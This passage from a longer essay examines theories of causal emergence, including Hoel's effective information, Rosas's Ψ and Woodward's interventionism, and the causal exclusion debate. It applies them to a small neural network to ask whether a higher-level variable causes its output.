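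So the disagreement is about whether being more necessary makes something a stronger cause, much like the disagreement over proportionality that Woodward has with List and Menzies. A numerical score is unlikely to settle it, since anyone who computes the score has already decided that necessity counts. Hoel has a stronger case in noisy systems, where an individual state may not be sufficient for any particular successor, but being in one group of states is sufficient for the next state to be in another group.

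### Scoring every grouping

A single path leaves out most of the possible groupings. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) calculate CP for all of them, which means 4,140 groupings for eight states. They credit each grouping only with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP of any finer grouping that can be merged into it. Most get no credit, and the few that do form what Jansma and Hoel call the system's emergent hierarchy.

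One of their examples has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle and two sinks, where the system ends up. Only five of the 52 possible descriptions contribute. The largest contribution comes from grouping the states into source, cycle and sinks, which is the description a person would probably choose. On the first layer of our network, only two of the fifteen descriptions contribute. The finest description contributes 0.75 and the three-state description 0.25.

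Jansma and Hoel call a system top-heavy if most of these contributions come from very coarse descriptions and bottom-heavy if most come from fine ones. They grew networks of 40 nodes, varying how strongly each new node preferred to attach to nodes that already had many connections, and treated the connections as possible moves between states. The systems were bottom-heavy when this preference was weak and top-heavy when it was strong. They also built systems in which exactly one coarse description contributes. One has seven states arranged in cycles, and at each step it moves to the next state of its cycle with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. Only one of its 877 descriptions adds anything.

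They set each state equally often at every scale. They argue that we find out what a light switch does by comparing "up" with "down", without counting the atoms in each position. Their method assumes that we know every transition probability, and it has so far covered only small systems. Even for systems of 40 states, they sample paths instead of trying every grouping, which would be impossible for a layer with thousands of units.

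### Information that no single unit has

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, define causal emergence differently, by comparing a higher-level variable with the separate parts of a system rather than with its complete state. The variable is causally emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. (A stricter version requires that no group of up to k parts does.) They prove that a system has an emergent variable exactly when its parts have synergy about the system's future, which means that together they give information about it that none gives alone.

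One of their simplest examples is parity, which records whether the number of 1s in a row of binary digits is even. If the parity of the whole row determines one digit at the next step, and the other digits are coin flips, the whole row predicts that digit perfectly even though no single digit predicts anything. They call this downward causation, because a property of the whole affects one part. They use the term causal decoupling for cases where a property of the whole predicts its own future and no part has any influence on it.

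For two digits, even parity means that the digits are equal, so B1 is the parity of x1 and x2. Knowing only x1 says nothing about a, and neither does knowing only x2, but together they determine it. To measure emergence, Rosas and colleagues take the information that the higher-level variable gives about its own later value and subtract the information that each part gives separately. They call the result Ψ, and a positive value is enough to show emergence. If we treat the network's successive layers as moments in time and make all inputs equally likely, we can calculate Ψ for B1:

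- If the parts are x1 and x2, Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.
- If the parts are h1 and h2, each gives 0.31 bits about a, so Ψ is 1 − 0.31 − 0.31, or about 0.38 bits.
- In the second hidden layer, one unit holds a and so determines B1. By one of the paper's results, a variable that a single part determines can't be emergent.

The same variable is thus emergent in one layer but not in the next. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence depends on how we divide a system into parts. In a network, the result therefore depends on how the units store a variable as well as on what the variable does.

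Ψ takes little computation even for large systems, and Rosas and colleagues applied it to recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque that was reaching for things. They trained a program to estimate the position of the animal's wrist from the recordings, and Ψ for this estimate was positive. A Ψ of 0 or below, by contrast, is inconclusive. If several parts carry the same information, Ψ subtracts it several times. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that this can hide emergence in large systems, and they correct for it by adding the repeated information back in stages. The problem matters for neural networks, where many units may carry the same information.

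This account is easier to reconcile with Kim's than Hoel's is. Rosas and colleagues define supervenience so that the higher-level variable adds no predictive power once we know the complete state. They also point out that, if we measure both levels on the same data, the higher level cannot carry more information about the future than the complete state does. B1 predicts the future better than h1 or h2 alone, but not better than the pattern (h1, h2). As Kim replied to Block, B1's competitor is the pattern, so he can accept this kind of emergence without changing his argument.

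Rosas and colleagues object that effective information (EI) may include transitions that a system never makes, since the experimenter sets every state equally often. Hoel, in turn, objects to mutual information calculated from observations because it depends on how varied those observations were. A gate that perfectly copies its input would score low if its input rarely changed.

### Levels that predict themselves

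The last account concerns whether a higher level is self-contained. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) observe that we can predict what a program will do without knowing anything about the transistors. (This Geiger is not the one who works on causal abstraction.) If a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever the hardware is doing. The researchers ask when a system that nobody designed has a self-contained level like this.

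Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarser one that we calculate from it. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information. In other words, once we know the past of Z, knowing the past of X doesn't improve our predictions of Z. A standard model of gas in two connected chambers has this property. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and may move it to the other chamber. The number of molecules in each chamber predicts its own future as well as a full list of which molecule is where.

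Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. They group the detailed histories of X that lead to the same predictions about Z, and do the same for the histories of Z. If the two sets of groups match one to one, every difference in X that matters to Z is visible in Z, and they say that Z causes its own future. They prove that causal closure and informational closure are equivalent. This supports claims about interventions if we observe the whole system, but otherwise only claims about prediction.

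On inputs of 0s and 1s, the algorithm's variables are closed in this sense because they meet Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance, which closure restates in terms of prediction. Closure also matches what interpretability researchers mean by an algorithm better than the highest EI does, since a closed level can leave out any distinction that doesn't affect its own future.

But closure doesn't pick out one level. In the first layer, both B1 and the three-state description predict their own next value perfectly. Even pure noise is closed, because nothing at any level predicts it. Rosas and colleagues deal with such trivial cases by comparing the computations at each level and treating levels that carry out the same computation as equivalent. Hoel objects that closure shows only that a higher-level description is a valid summary, and doesn't measure what it adds. If a system has eight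 states and always stays in the one it starts in, we can merge the states into two perfectly self-contained groups of four. Their CP is 1, the same as for the eight separate states, so by Hoel's measure the two groups add nothing.

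## Must the units be held fixed when the higher-level variable is tested?

Every experiment on B1 so far has also changed h1 or h2, which would be a mistake in an ordinary experiment. A researcher testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure does not change the patients' diets at the same time, because diet also affects blood pressure and nobody could tell which change had lowered it. The same problem arises for B1 because h1 and h2, the units that realise it, also affect the output. It cannot be avoided, since B1 cannot change unless h1 or h2 changes.

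The definition of a direct cause that Millière and Buckner take from Woodward requires us to hold all the other variables in the system fixed. If those include a variable's own realisers, no higher-level variable can meet the definition. If they don't, someone has to explain which variables an experimenter may leave free, and why this doesn't count variables that do nothing as causes.

### Baumgartner's argument

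Baumgartner argued in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009) that Woodward's original 2003 theory rules out higher-level causes of micro-level effects. The argument depends on how the theory defines an intervention on X with respect to Y. The intervention must change X and override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

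Suppose an experimenter changes B1 from 1 to 0 by writing (1, 0) over (0, 0). This changes h1, which affects y by a route that does not run through B1, because h1 realises B1 and does not cause it. So the experimenter has not intervened on B1 with respect to y. Every other way of changing B1 also changes h1 or h2, so no such intervention is possible. By the original theory, B1 does not cause y.

Leaving h1 and h2 off the list of variables does not help. Woodward made causation relative to a chosen set of variables, but not interventions, so a manipulation must avoid every other cause of y, listed or not. Without this requirement, a researcher could lower the air pressure, leave pressure off the list, and conclude that the falling barometer had caused the storm.

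Baumgartner assumes less than Kim. Kim assumes that the physical cause is sufficient for its effect, while Baumgartner assumes only that it makes some difference. If the hardware added a little random noise to y, no pattern in h1 and h2 would guarantee an exact output, but Baumgartner's argument would still apply. His argument also doesn't require a ban on overdetermination. In the earlier example of two units p and q that are each sufficient for z = 1, we can hold q at 0 and switch p on and off, and z changes with it. The same test works for q, so Woodward's theory counts both units as causes. Baumgartner's argument rules out B1 because it can't vary on its own, whether or not y already has a cause.

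Baumgartner grants that this conflicts with how people talk. If Shamus is reaching for the phone to make a risky investment and we tell him about a credit crunch, his arm relaxes, and it seems natural to say that we changed his movement by changing his belief. But the news also changed his brain, which is another cause of the movement, so telling him does not meet Woodward's conditions.

### The same conclusion from Bayesian networks

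Alexander Gebharter reached a similar result from causal Bayesian networks, which combine diagrams of arrows between variables with probabilities for the variables' values. Two conditions connect the arrows to the probabilities. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once we know its direct causes. Under the minimality condition, we cannot delete any arrow without breaking the Markov condition. If fire causes smoke and smoke sets off an alarm, then once we know about the smoke, learning about the fire does not change the probability of the alarm, so we should not draw an arrow from fire to alarm.

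Gebharter extends both rules to diagrams in which an arrow can also run from a realiser to the variable it realises. In our network, we draw one arrow from the pattern in h1 and h2 to y and another from the pattern to B1. Once we know the pattern, we know B1 with certainty, so B1 tells us nothing more about y, which means that the pattern screens off B1 from y. The minimality condition forbids an arrow from B1 to y because it would be superfluous. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, restate the argument to answer it, and they point out that it does not need sufficient physical causes either.

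Gebharter's conclusion follows only if we assume a direct arrow from the pattern to y. In the network, if the second pair always matches and the inputs are 0s and 1s, B1 also screens off the pattern from y. Once we know that B1 is 0, y is 0.01 whichever pattern realises it. So a diagram with arrows from the pattern to B1 and from B1 to y, but none directly from the pattern to y, also satisfies both rules. The network's wiring is a good reason to assume the direct arrow, but then the wiring is what excludes B1, since the probabilities fit either diagram.

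Stern and Eva accept the extended rules but reply that a missing arrow in one diagram does not rule out a causal relation. In a standard example, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. If the two effects cancel exactly, a diagram containing only pills and thrombosis has no arrow, although the pills do affect thrombosis. Similarly, if all sixteen inputs to our network are equally likely, B1 and the answer are uncorrelated, because an unequal first pair leads to "no" when the second pair matches and to "yes" when it does not. The arrow from B1 to the answer appears only when we add B2. Stern and Eva therefore require a cause to have a path to its effect in at least one suitable diagram, rather than in all of them.

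For B1, that diagram can contain just B1, B2 and the answer. A suitable diagram is usually required to include every common cause of its variables. Sales of ice cream and suntan lotion rise together because of the weather, so a diagram without the weather would suggest a false connection. But the pattern in h1 and h2 does not cause B1, so it is not a common cause of B1 and the answer, and the usual rule lets the diagram omit it. A defender of Kim can propose a stricter rule, on which a diagram must also include anything that realises one of its variables and causes another. The diagram would then have to include the pattern, and there would be no arrow from B1 to the answer.

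Stern and Eva say that people with independent reasons to believe in higher-level causes have a reason to prefer the usual rule to the stricter one. They do not claim to refute the stricter rule, and they say that some philosophers are content to give up such causes. As a compromise, they suggest including the realiser only when it still makes a difference once we know the higher-level variable. Total cholesterol shows why one might want this. If high-density cholesterol protects against heart disease and low-density cholesterol promotes it, a person with 80 units of the first and 120 of the second has a higher risk than a person with 120 and 80, though both total 200. So total cholesterol is not a good candidate for a cause.

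This compromise is close to a probabilistic version of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, and it gives the same results for B1. Stern and Eva acknowledge that it has a drawback. Economists say that productivity affects growth, but hours worked and value produced probably matter beyond the productivity they determine, so the compromise would rule out that claim and many others like it.

### Woodward's revision and Weslake's defence of it

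Woodward's first response did not show that higher-level variables are causes. In 2008 he wrote that a causal claim has no clear meaning if the interventions it concerns are logically or conceptually impossible. Baumgartner objected that "the pain caused the movement" then avoids being false only because it is meaningless or, at best, outside the scope of the theory.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, changed the definitions so that an intervention on B1 may change the units that realise it, and a test of B1 holds fixed only variables that are not related to it by supervenience. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, explains that the old requirement to hold those units fixed would make every higher-level variable causally inert. He treats an intervention on such a variable as changing its realiser at the same time.

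Weslake reaches the same result by allowing variables into the same causal model only if we can set them independently of each other. We cannot do this for B1 and its units, so they never appear in the same model. A manipulation of B1 then has to avoid only the other causes of y that could share a model with B1.

The exemption does not cover every variable that tracks B1 on ordinary inputs. Suppose we add a unit u that copies a but has a weight of 0 to the output. On ordinary inputs u tracks B1 perfectly, but an experimenter can set u separately from h1 and h2, so the exemption does not apply to u. If we hold h1 and h2 fixed and change u, y stays the same, so u has no effect on y. Weslake makes the same point about dualism, the view that the mind is not physical at all. If a mental state could change without any physical change, the physical causes would have to be held fixed in the test,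 and changing the mental state would then have no effect.

Weslake gives several reasons for not holding realisers fixed. We hold other causes fixed because they might have produced the effect without the factor we are testing, but a factor's own realiser cannot occur without it. The comparison we would need may also not exist. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that a probability conditional on something impossible has no value. An example is the probability of "no" given that B1 is 1 and the units hold (1, 0). Scientists also don't control for realisers when they test higher-level causes.

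The old demand would also rule out far more than B1. For any variable we can invent another that depends on it logically, such as "h1 is above 0.5". Experimenters cannot change h1 from 0 to 1 while holding that variable fixed, so if they had to hold such variables fixed, h1 would not cause anything either. An exclusionist could answer that they have to hold only realisers fixed, but the bits in the computer's memory realise h1, and h1 cannot change while they stay the same. This is Block's worry about causal powers draining away, applied to experiments. Weslake does not call these arguments decisive, but the last one is hard to answer for anyone who wants to keep activations as causes.

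### An idle variable in the same two units

The revised test may still not be strict enough. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner accepts that revisions like Woodward's remove the contradiction between interventionism and higher-level causes. But he argues that the revised test cannot provide the experimental evidence for those causes that philosophers such as Shapiro and Sober had hoped for. Any manipulation of a higher-level variable also changes its realiser, so we would expect the effect to change whether the variable is a real cause or an idle one.

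We can check this on a variable that the output doesn't depend on. Let G be 1 when h1 is greater than h2, and 0 otherwise. On inputs of 0s and 1s, G is 1 only for the pattern (1, 0). Like B1, G supervenes on h1 and h2. The next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so once a is fixed, G makes no difference to anything downstream.

Suppose the second pair matches. If we change G from 1 to 0 by replacing (1, 0) with (0, 0), the answer changes from "no" to "yes". G therefore counts as a cause by Woodward's permissive criterion, which does not require the units to stay fixed. But if we change G from 1 to 0 by replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1), the answer stays "no". The first replacement changed the answer only because it also changed a.

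| Test, with the second pair equal | B1 | G |
|---|---|---|
| Can it change while h1 and h2 stay fixed? | no | no |
| Does it get an arrow to the answer if the diagram includes the pattern and its arrow? | no | no |
| Does some change to it change the answer? | yes | yes |
| Does every change from one of its values to the other change the answer? | yes | no |
| Once it is fixed, is its realiser irrelevant to the answer? | yes | no |
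| Does it change the answer while the other variable stays fixed? | yes | no |

Baumgartner's reading of the original theory and Gebharter's argument reject both variables, so neither distinguishes a variable that the network uses from one that it doesn't. The permissive criterion, combined with the exemption for realisers, accepts both variables, which supports Baumgartner's complaint against the weakest version of the revised test. Woodward can still distinguish them, because his stricter criterion and conditional irrelevance both favour B1. Stern and Eva's compromise also favours B1.

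The last row of the table is an ordinary controlled experiment, with B1 and G each serving as the control for the other. If we hold G at 0 and change B1 by replacing (0, 0) with (0, 1), the answer changes. If we hold B1 at 0 and change G by replacing (0, 1) with (1, 0), it does not. No pattern that the inputs produce makes both variables 1, but we can create that combination by writing (0.5, −0.5), provided we define B1 by the sum a. Then a is 0, h1 is greater than h2, and the answer is "yes", as it is for (0, 0). So when we test a higher-level variable, we can hold another higher-level variable fixed, even though we cannot hold all of the tested variable's units fixed.

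Baumgartner is right that no experiment can separate the claim that B1 and the pattern both cause the answer from the claim that only the pattern does. An interventionist can reply with a slogan from Woodward's 2003 book, "No causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations", and conclude that the two claims do not differ. But anyone who says this cannot also cite the experiments as evidence for the first claim over the second. The experiments do show that the answer depends on B1 and not on G, which is what an interpretability researcher usually wants to know.

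Weslake finds a different gap in the revised theory, which concerns higher-level variables that depend partly on things that make no difference to the effect. For example, the meaning of a pocket calculator's internal states depends on both its physical state and how people interpret it. If we hold the interpretation fixed, we can change the meaning only by changing the physical state, which also changes the display. The revised test then counts the meaning as a cause of the display, which Weslake thinks is wrong. But rejecting all such variables would go too far, because the presence of air is a cause of a match lighting even though air includes gases that make no difference to whether it lights. Weslake concludes that interventionists still need to explain how the two cases differ. The gap does not affect B1, which depends only on h1 and h2, but it does affect the claim that what B1 means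 to us causes the answer.

### What people say when asked

Kim presents exclusion as following from a "perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested whether people without philosophical training share that understanding. They recruited participants online in the United States and asked them to imagine studying a plant called a yorgi, which gives lizards a harmless condition called arteritis. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy "alpha-molecules" that crack the lining of the arteries. Others read that a second kind of yorgi consists of pointed "beta-molecules" that tear it. (Some read a parallel story about rocks.)

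In the first experiment, 68 participants had to choose whether a particular yorgi caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it consisted of alpha-molecules. If people thought like Kim, they should have preferred the molecules more strongly when yorgis came in two kinds. Instead, participants clearly favoured the molecules when there was one kind and showed no significant preference when there were two.

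The second experiment let its 322 participants say that both answers were true. It also varied the wording, because some philosophers think that exclusion seems right only if we think of causes as physically producing their effects. The table gives the results for participants who read about two kinds and agreed that a yorgi (or rock) is nothing more than its molecules (or particles).

| Wording of the question | Only the kind | Only the molecules | Both |
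|---|---|---|---|
| "made the difference" | 22.6% | 22.6% | 54.8% |
| "caused" | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| "physically produced" | 9.7% | 12.9% | 77.4% |

Most people accepted both causes, and asking about physical production did not make them significantly more likely to exclude the higher-level one. Few agreed with List and Menzies that only the kind was a cause, though more did when there were two kinds than when there was one.

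A third experiment, with 218 participants, gave the condition two forms as well. Alpha-molecules stretched the lining and beta-molecules made tiny holes in it. Most people again said that both the yorgis and the molecules caused the arteritis. But between 64 and 71 per cent of those who accepted that yorgis are only molecules said that the molecules alone caused the tiny holes, compared with 10 to 19 per cent when there was only one kind of yorgi. Blanchard and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that people reject overdetermination of lower-level effects. A simpler explanation is that people may have noticed that the realiser makes a difference to this effect, as it does to the exact value of y in the larger network. Being a yorgi does not guarantee holes, since the other kind of yorgi only stretches the lining.

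These results count against Kim's claim that exclusion is part of the ordinary notion of a cause. They don't show that exclusion is false, and Blanchard and colleagues say that a position can conflict with common judgements and still follow from a good theory of causation. The participants judged stories about invented plants and rocks, and some may have accepted "because it is a yorgi" as a useful explanation without thinking hard about what produced what. They also weren't asked whether an experimenter should hold the molecules fixed, and Baumgartner's argument depends on the answer to that question. He already accepts that ordinary speech conflicts with his view.

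## Does the higher level's advantage come from how the test is set up?

Hoel's case for stronger causes at higher levels rests on comparing the effective information (EI) of different descriptions. In the first layer of our small network, the finest description of the first pair has an EI of 1.5 bits, and the description that merges the two equal inputs has 1.585 bits. The layer does the same thing in both calculations, which differ only in how often the imagined experimenter sets each input.

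### One test for both levels

To score the finest description, the experimenter sets each of the four inputs a quarter of the time. To score the three-state description, they set "equal", (1, 0) and (0, 1) a third of the time each. They split "equal" evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they set each of those a sixth of the time. The second test is also a valid experiment on the four separate inputs, so we can score every description on both tests.

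| How often the experimenter sets (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | Four separate inputs | "equal", (1, 0), (0, 1) | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 0.918 bits |

Hoel compares 1.5 from the first row with 1.585 from the second. Within each row, the three-state description only ties with the finest one, and B1 scores lower than both.

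This holds for any system. Let X be the detailed cause and Y the detailed effect, and let U and V be coarser variables that we calculate from them. When Hoel's experimenter sets U to some value, they set X to a random member of that group, so every test of U is also a test of X with particular probabilities. If we keep those probabilities fixed, then

I(X; Y) = I(U; Y) + I(X; Y | U)

where I is mutual information. The last term is what the detailed cause tells us about the effect once we already know the coarse one. The equation holds because X determines U, so knowing U as well as X adds nothing. Information is never negative, so I(U; Y) can't exceed I(X; Y). By the same argument, replacing Y with its summary V can't raise the score, so I(U; V) can't exceed I(X; Y) either. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Calculating something from a signal cannot add information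 to it.

The equation also shows that the levels tie when the last term is zero. This happens if, once we fix the higher-level variable, its realiser makes no further difference to the effect, which is Woodward's conditional irrelevance. B1 fails this condition if the effect is the pattern in h1 and h2. Its value "different" leaves two patterns possible, so in the first row of the table B1 falls half a bit short of the exact pattern. If the effect is the sum a, B1 meets the condition and ties with the exact pattern.

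A higher-level description can therefore gain EI only because the test has changed. In Hoel's system with seven random states and one stable state, merging the seven raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. The test of the merged system sets the stable state half the time and each random state one time in fourteen. Under that test, the eight separate states also have an EI of 1 bit.

### Aaronson's criticism and Hoel's reply

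The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this his main objection to causal emergence in a 2017 blog post, jokingly titled *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He considers eight states, of which the first seven all lead to state 1 and the eighth stays where it is. If we start in each state equally often, the starting state gives 0.54 bits of information about the next one. If we merge the first seven into one group and start in each of the two groups equally often, the starting group gives 1 bit about the next one.

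Aaronson calls the difference a normalisation issue. An even spread over the eight states puts 7/8 of the probability on the merged group and 1/8 on the other, but the higher-level test gives each group one half. He would require the probabilities of the groups to follow from those of the states. Both levels then score 0.54, and no coarse description can score higher than the detailed one. He finds this unsurprising, since anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group, but not the other way round.

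He accepts that higher-level causes exist. In his example, he scratched his nose because it itched, and the particles in his nose obeyed the laws of physics. He sees no conflict between the two. He objects that a reductionist would find nothing to disagree with in Hoel's numbers.

Hoel replied on his website, The Intrinsic Perspective, that interventions on a higher-level variable are a different set from interventions on the states beneath it. A trial that randomises patients between two treatments does not randomise the molecules in their bodies. His light-switch argument applies here too, because if group probabilities had to follow from state probabilities, we would have to count the switch's atoms. Giving the detailed level the higher level's probabilities instead would mean treating the detailed level as if it were the higher one. His clearest example is a system with components A,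 B, C and D whose higher-level model omits D. Matching the tests would mean omitting D from the detailed test too, which would make the detailed description incomplete.

The light switch is a good argument against Aaronson's particular rule, but the data-processing argument doesn't need that rule. If we test "up" and "down" equally often, and give each arrangement of atoms the probability it has in that test, the detailed description does at least as well as the higher-level one. It seems wrong to say that this turns the detailed level into the higher one, because the experimenter still sets exact states and records exact results, and a table of transition probabilities doesn't require using every row equally often.

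Hoel's analogy with error-correcting codes supports the same conclusion. In the analogy, the system's detailed states are the signals, and a channel's capacity is defined by the best use of its signals. So if the user of the finest description may also choose the best test, that description reaches the system's capacity by definition. A coarse description can reach the same capacity with a simpler test, but it cannot exceed it.

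In the same reply, Hoel says a stronger criticism would be that nobody has proved EI is the only good measure of causal strength, or the best one, and that a better measure might not favour higher levels.

### Merging states that do different things

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) point out that Hoel's search sometimes merges states whose effects differ. Few people object to merging states that have the same effects. When the effects differ, though, an intervention on the merged state is ambiguous, because its result depends on which of the original states the experimenter happens to set. Total cholesterol, from Stern and Eva's argument, is ambiguous in this way.

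Hoel's definition gives every such intervention a definite result by averaging over the group's members with equal weight. It is as if raising total cholesterol always meant raising both components by the same amount. Eberhardt and Lee question whether an intervention should be an average. Setting a thermostat would mean averaging over every arrangement of particles with the right temperature, including very uneven ones that behave nothing like an ordinary room. They think it more realistic to use the single arrangement closest to the actual one. Averaging can also give a result that no member produces. If one member of a group kills a caged animal and the other leaves it alive, the average intervention leaves the animal half dead.

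They also searched numerically for systems in which the merged states differ as much as possible. In one system with three states, the first is about equally likely to lead to either of two states, while the second leads to a single state with probability 0.7. Their rows of probabilities differ by a total of 0.8, out of a maximum of 2, yet merging them gives the highest EI. After a tiny change in one row, the search no longer merges them, although they still resemble each other more than either resembles the third state.

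An example with rounder numbers shows how this happens. Suppose states 1 and 2 each stay put with probability 0.7 and switch to the other with probability 0.3, while state 3 always stays put. Here too the absolute differences between the first two rows add up to 0.8. The three separate states have an EI of 0.997 bits, and merging the first two gives exactly 1 bit, so the search merges them. If we change 0.7 to 0.71 and 0.3 to 0.29, the separate states have an EI of 1.006 bits and the search keeps them separate.

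This merger may be harmless, though, because states 1 and 2 differ only in which of the two comes next, and the system stays in the merged group either way. Eberhardt and Lee accept that ambiguity depends on how finely we describe the effect. To predict exactly where a penalty kick will enter the goal, we need a very precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper deciding whether to dive left or right needs much less. Eberhardt and Lee therefore recommend grouping causes and effects separately, whereas Hoel's original theory groups both in the same way. Whether B1 is too coarse also depends on the effect.

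Other mergers raise the score but make the predictions less accurate. Suppose state 1 leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, state 2 leads to state 3 one time in ten and otherwise to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and state 3 always leads back to itself. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score from 0.79 bits to 0.86. But the merged description gives a 5 per cent chance of reaching state 3 at the next step, when the chance is 0 from state 1 and 10 per cent from state 2.

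### Looking less often

Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection is that the higher-level description in Hoel's theory can depend on whether we find it before or after skipping every other time step. If the description captures something about the system, the order shouldn't matter. They give a system of three states in which one order merges two of the states and the other merges none, and they report that the order matters in most systems.

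Even in a system without noise, whether we find causal emergence can depend on how often we look at the system. Suppose state 3 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1, and states 1 and 4 stay where they are. Over one step, the four separate states have an EI of 1.5 bits, and no grouping scores as high. Over two steps, states 1, 2 and 3 all end in state 1, so the separate states have an EI of only 0.81 bits, while merging those three states gives 1 bit.

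The same happens when different mechanisms follow one another, as the layers of a network do. The three-state description is the best one for the first layer. But if we score the two layers together, from the input pair to the unit that holds a, the three-state description gets 0.918 bits, less than the 1 bit that both B1 and the four separate inputs get. Eberhardt and Lee conclude that Hoel's descriptions are tailored to the start and end points that the investigator picks, and don't generalise beyond them. Some of this dependence is reasonable in a network, because the first layer does pass on which item was larger and the next layer does discard it.

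### The system or the investigator

Eberhardt and Lee leave open whether Hoel's theory describes systems or only what an investigator knows about them, because they see a problem either way. If it describes systems, the averaging and the even tests add features to the description that come from the modeller. If it describes an investigator's knowledge, the investigator should be free to use other probabilities, for instance based on what they know about the subject, and many higher-level descriptions would then be acceptable instead of one being the best. They add that a channel's capacity concerns how a sender ought to use it. A system may never visit its states in the proportions that the best test requires, so a high EI shows potential causal emergence, but not that the system uses it.

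Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that the theory supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, in which a higher-level description explains or predicts better given our limited abilities. EI relies on an interventionist notion of causation, and Dewhurst thinks we can use this notion to identify which causal explanations work, but not to show that anything has new causal powers. He also uses a point central to Baumgartner's argument, that every intervention on a higher-level variable also changes what realises it. He infers that if moving to the higher level increased causal power, there should be a matching increase at the lower level, since the lower level has undergone the same intervention. The calculation with matched tests makes this precise, because it scores both descriptions using one experiment on the inputs.

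Dewhurst still finds the theory useful. He connects it with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, which are regularities that we can describe more efficiently than by listing every detail. Describing a system differently doesn't change it, but whether one description is more efficient than another is an objective question, so a real pattern isn't just a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks that causation consists only of such informational relations could go further and say that higher-level causes really emerge, in a weak sense. In a comment on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel says that causal emergence is neither strong nor weak emergence, because the causal relationships at the higher level really are stronger.

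The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) adds a practical objection. Calculating EI requires the system's detailed dynamics and a way of grouping its states, and researchers seldom have both. For a trained network, they have the dynamics, in the form of the weights, but are still looking for the grouping.

### What the revised theory repairs

Hoel has since revised the theory, and The Intrinsic Perspective's *I figured out how to engineer emergence* presents the new version as negating older criticisms. Hoel still recommends an even test at each level, for the reason he gave about light switches, but he argues that the new score, CP, no longer depends on it. For the system with two groups of four states, he uses the observed frequencies at both levels, so that the group frequencies follow from the state frequencies, as Aaronson demanded. CP still rises when he merges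 each group.

This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. If we calculate CP from determinism and specificity, it equals the mutual information divided by log2(n), where n is the number of states in the description. With matched tests, merging states cannot raise the mutual information, but it does lower n. In the system with two groups of four, both levels carry 1 bit about the next state, while the divisor falls from 3 to 1. So CP measures how much of a description's capacity the system uses. That is a real property of the system under that description, but Aaronson could accept this without changing his position.

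The choice of test can also still determine which description has the highest CP. In the first layer of our network, with an even test at each level, the three-state description and B1 both have a CP of 1, and B1 adds nothing. If we instead test every level by setting the four inputs equally often, the four separate inputs have a CP of 0.75, the three-state description 0.946 and B1 1. B1 now makes a contribution of its own, although the network hasn't changed.

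The revised theory's consistency check answers Eberhardt and Lee more fully. Hoel runs the check from every starting state for five steps and discards any grouping that fails. It rejects the merger that predicted a 5 per cent chance of reaching state 3, and it accepts the merger of the 0.7 and 0.3 states, which ignores only differences inside the group.

It also answers part of the objection about time. If a grouping passes exactly, we can group the states and then run the system, or run it and then group the states, and get the same result after any number of steps. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, express this condition in category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps. In the example where state 3 leads to 2 and 2 to 1, merging states 1, 2 and 3 passes, and it has the highest CP over both one step and two. But the choice among groupings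 can still change with the end point, as it does between our network's first layer and its first two layers together.

The check needs a score alongside it, because merging every state into one always passes. The original theory had a score, EI, but Liu and Zhang point out that it maximised EI without counting the errors that a grouping introduced. They describe later work that also requires the higher-level states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. This would prevent some bad mergers, but it is hard to reconcile with multiple realisation. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely if we know only that B1 is 0, so a strict version of the requirement would rule out B1. It would do so because different detailed states can give B1 the same value, which is what makes B1 a higher-level variable.

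Zhang and colleagues take another approach, which doesn't require choosing a test. They calculate the singular values of the table of transition probabilities, which measure how strongly the table passes on different combinations of inputs. They then see how much the average rises when they drop the values near zero. For the first layer of our network, the singular values are 1.41, 1, 1 and 0, and dropping the zero raises the average from 0.85 to 1.14. This rise shows that the layer treats some inputs alike. But it is calculated from the detailed table alone, so it is no evidence that a higher-level variable causes more than its realiser.

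Liu and Zhang propose a definition for all such measures, on which a description shows emergence if it uses a grouping we allow, does more than rename things, and improves some chosen property. Once researchers have fixed these choices, anyone can check the result, so it isn't a matter of taste. But Liu and Zhang warn that without independent reasons for the choices, the definition may only restate that a preferred description does better on a preferred measure. They also say that meeting the definition doesn't show that the higher level is irreducible or adds anything new to the world.

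### Networks without noise

In a trained network, a higher-level variable can gain only by reducing degeneracy. Some of what the theory implies about B1 there does not depend on how the test is set up. B1 gives exactly as much information about a as the pattern in h1 and h2 does, however often the experimenter sets each of the three patterns. B1 = 0 is also always fully necessary for a = 1, while (1, 0) is not, provided the experimenter sometimes sets (0, 1).

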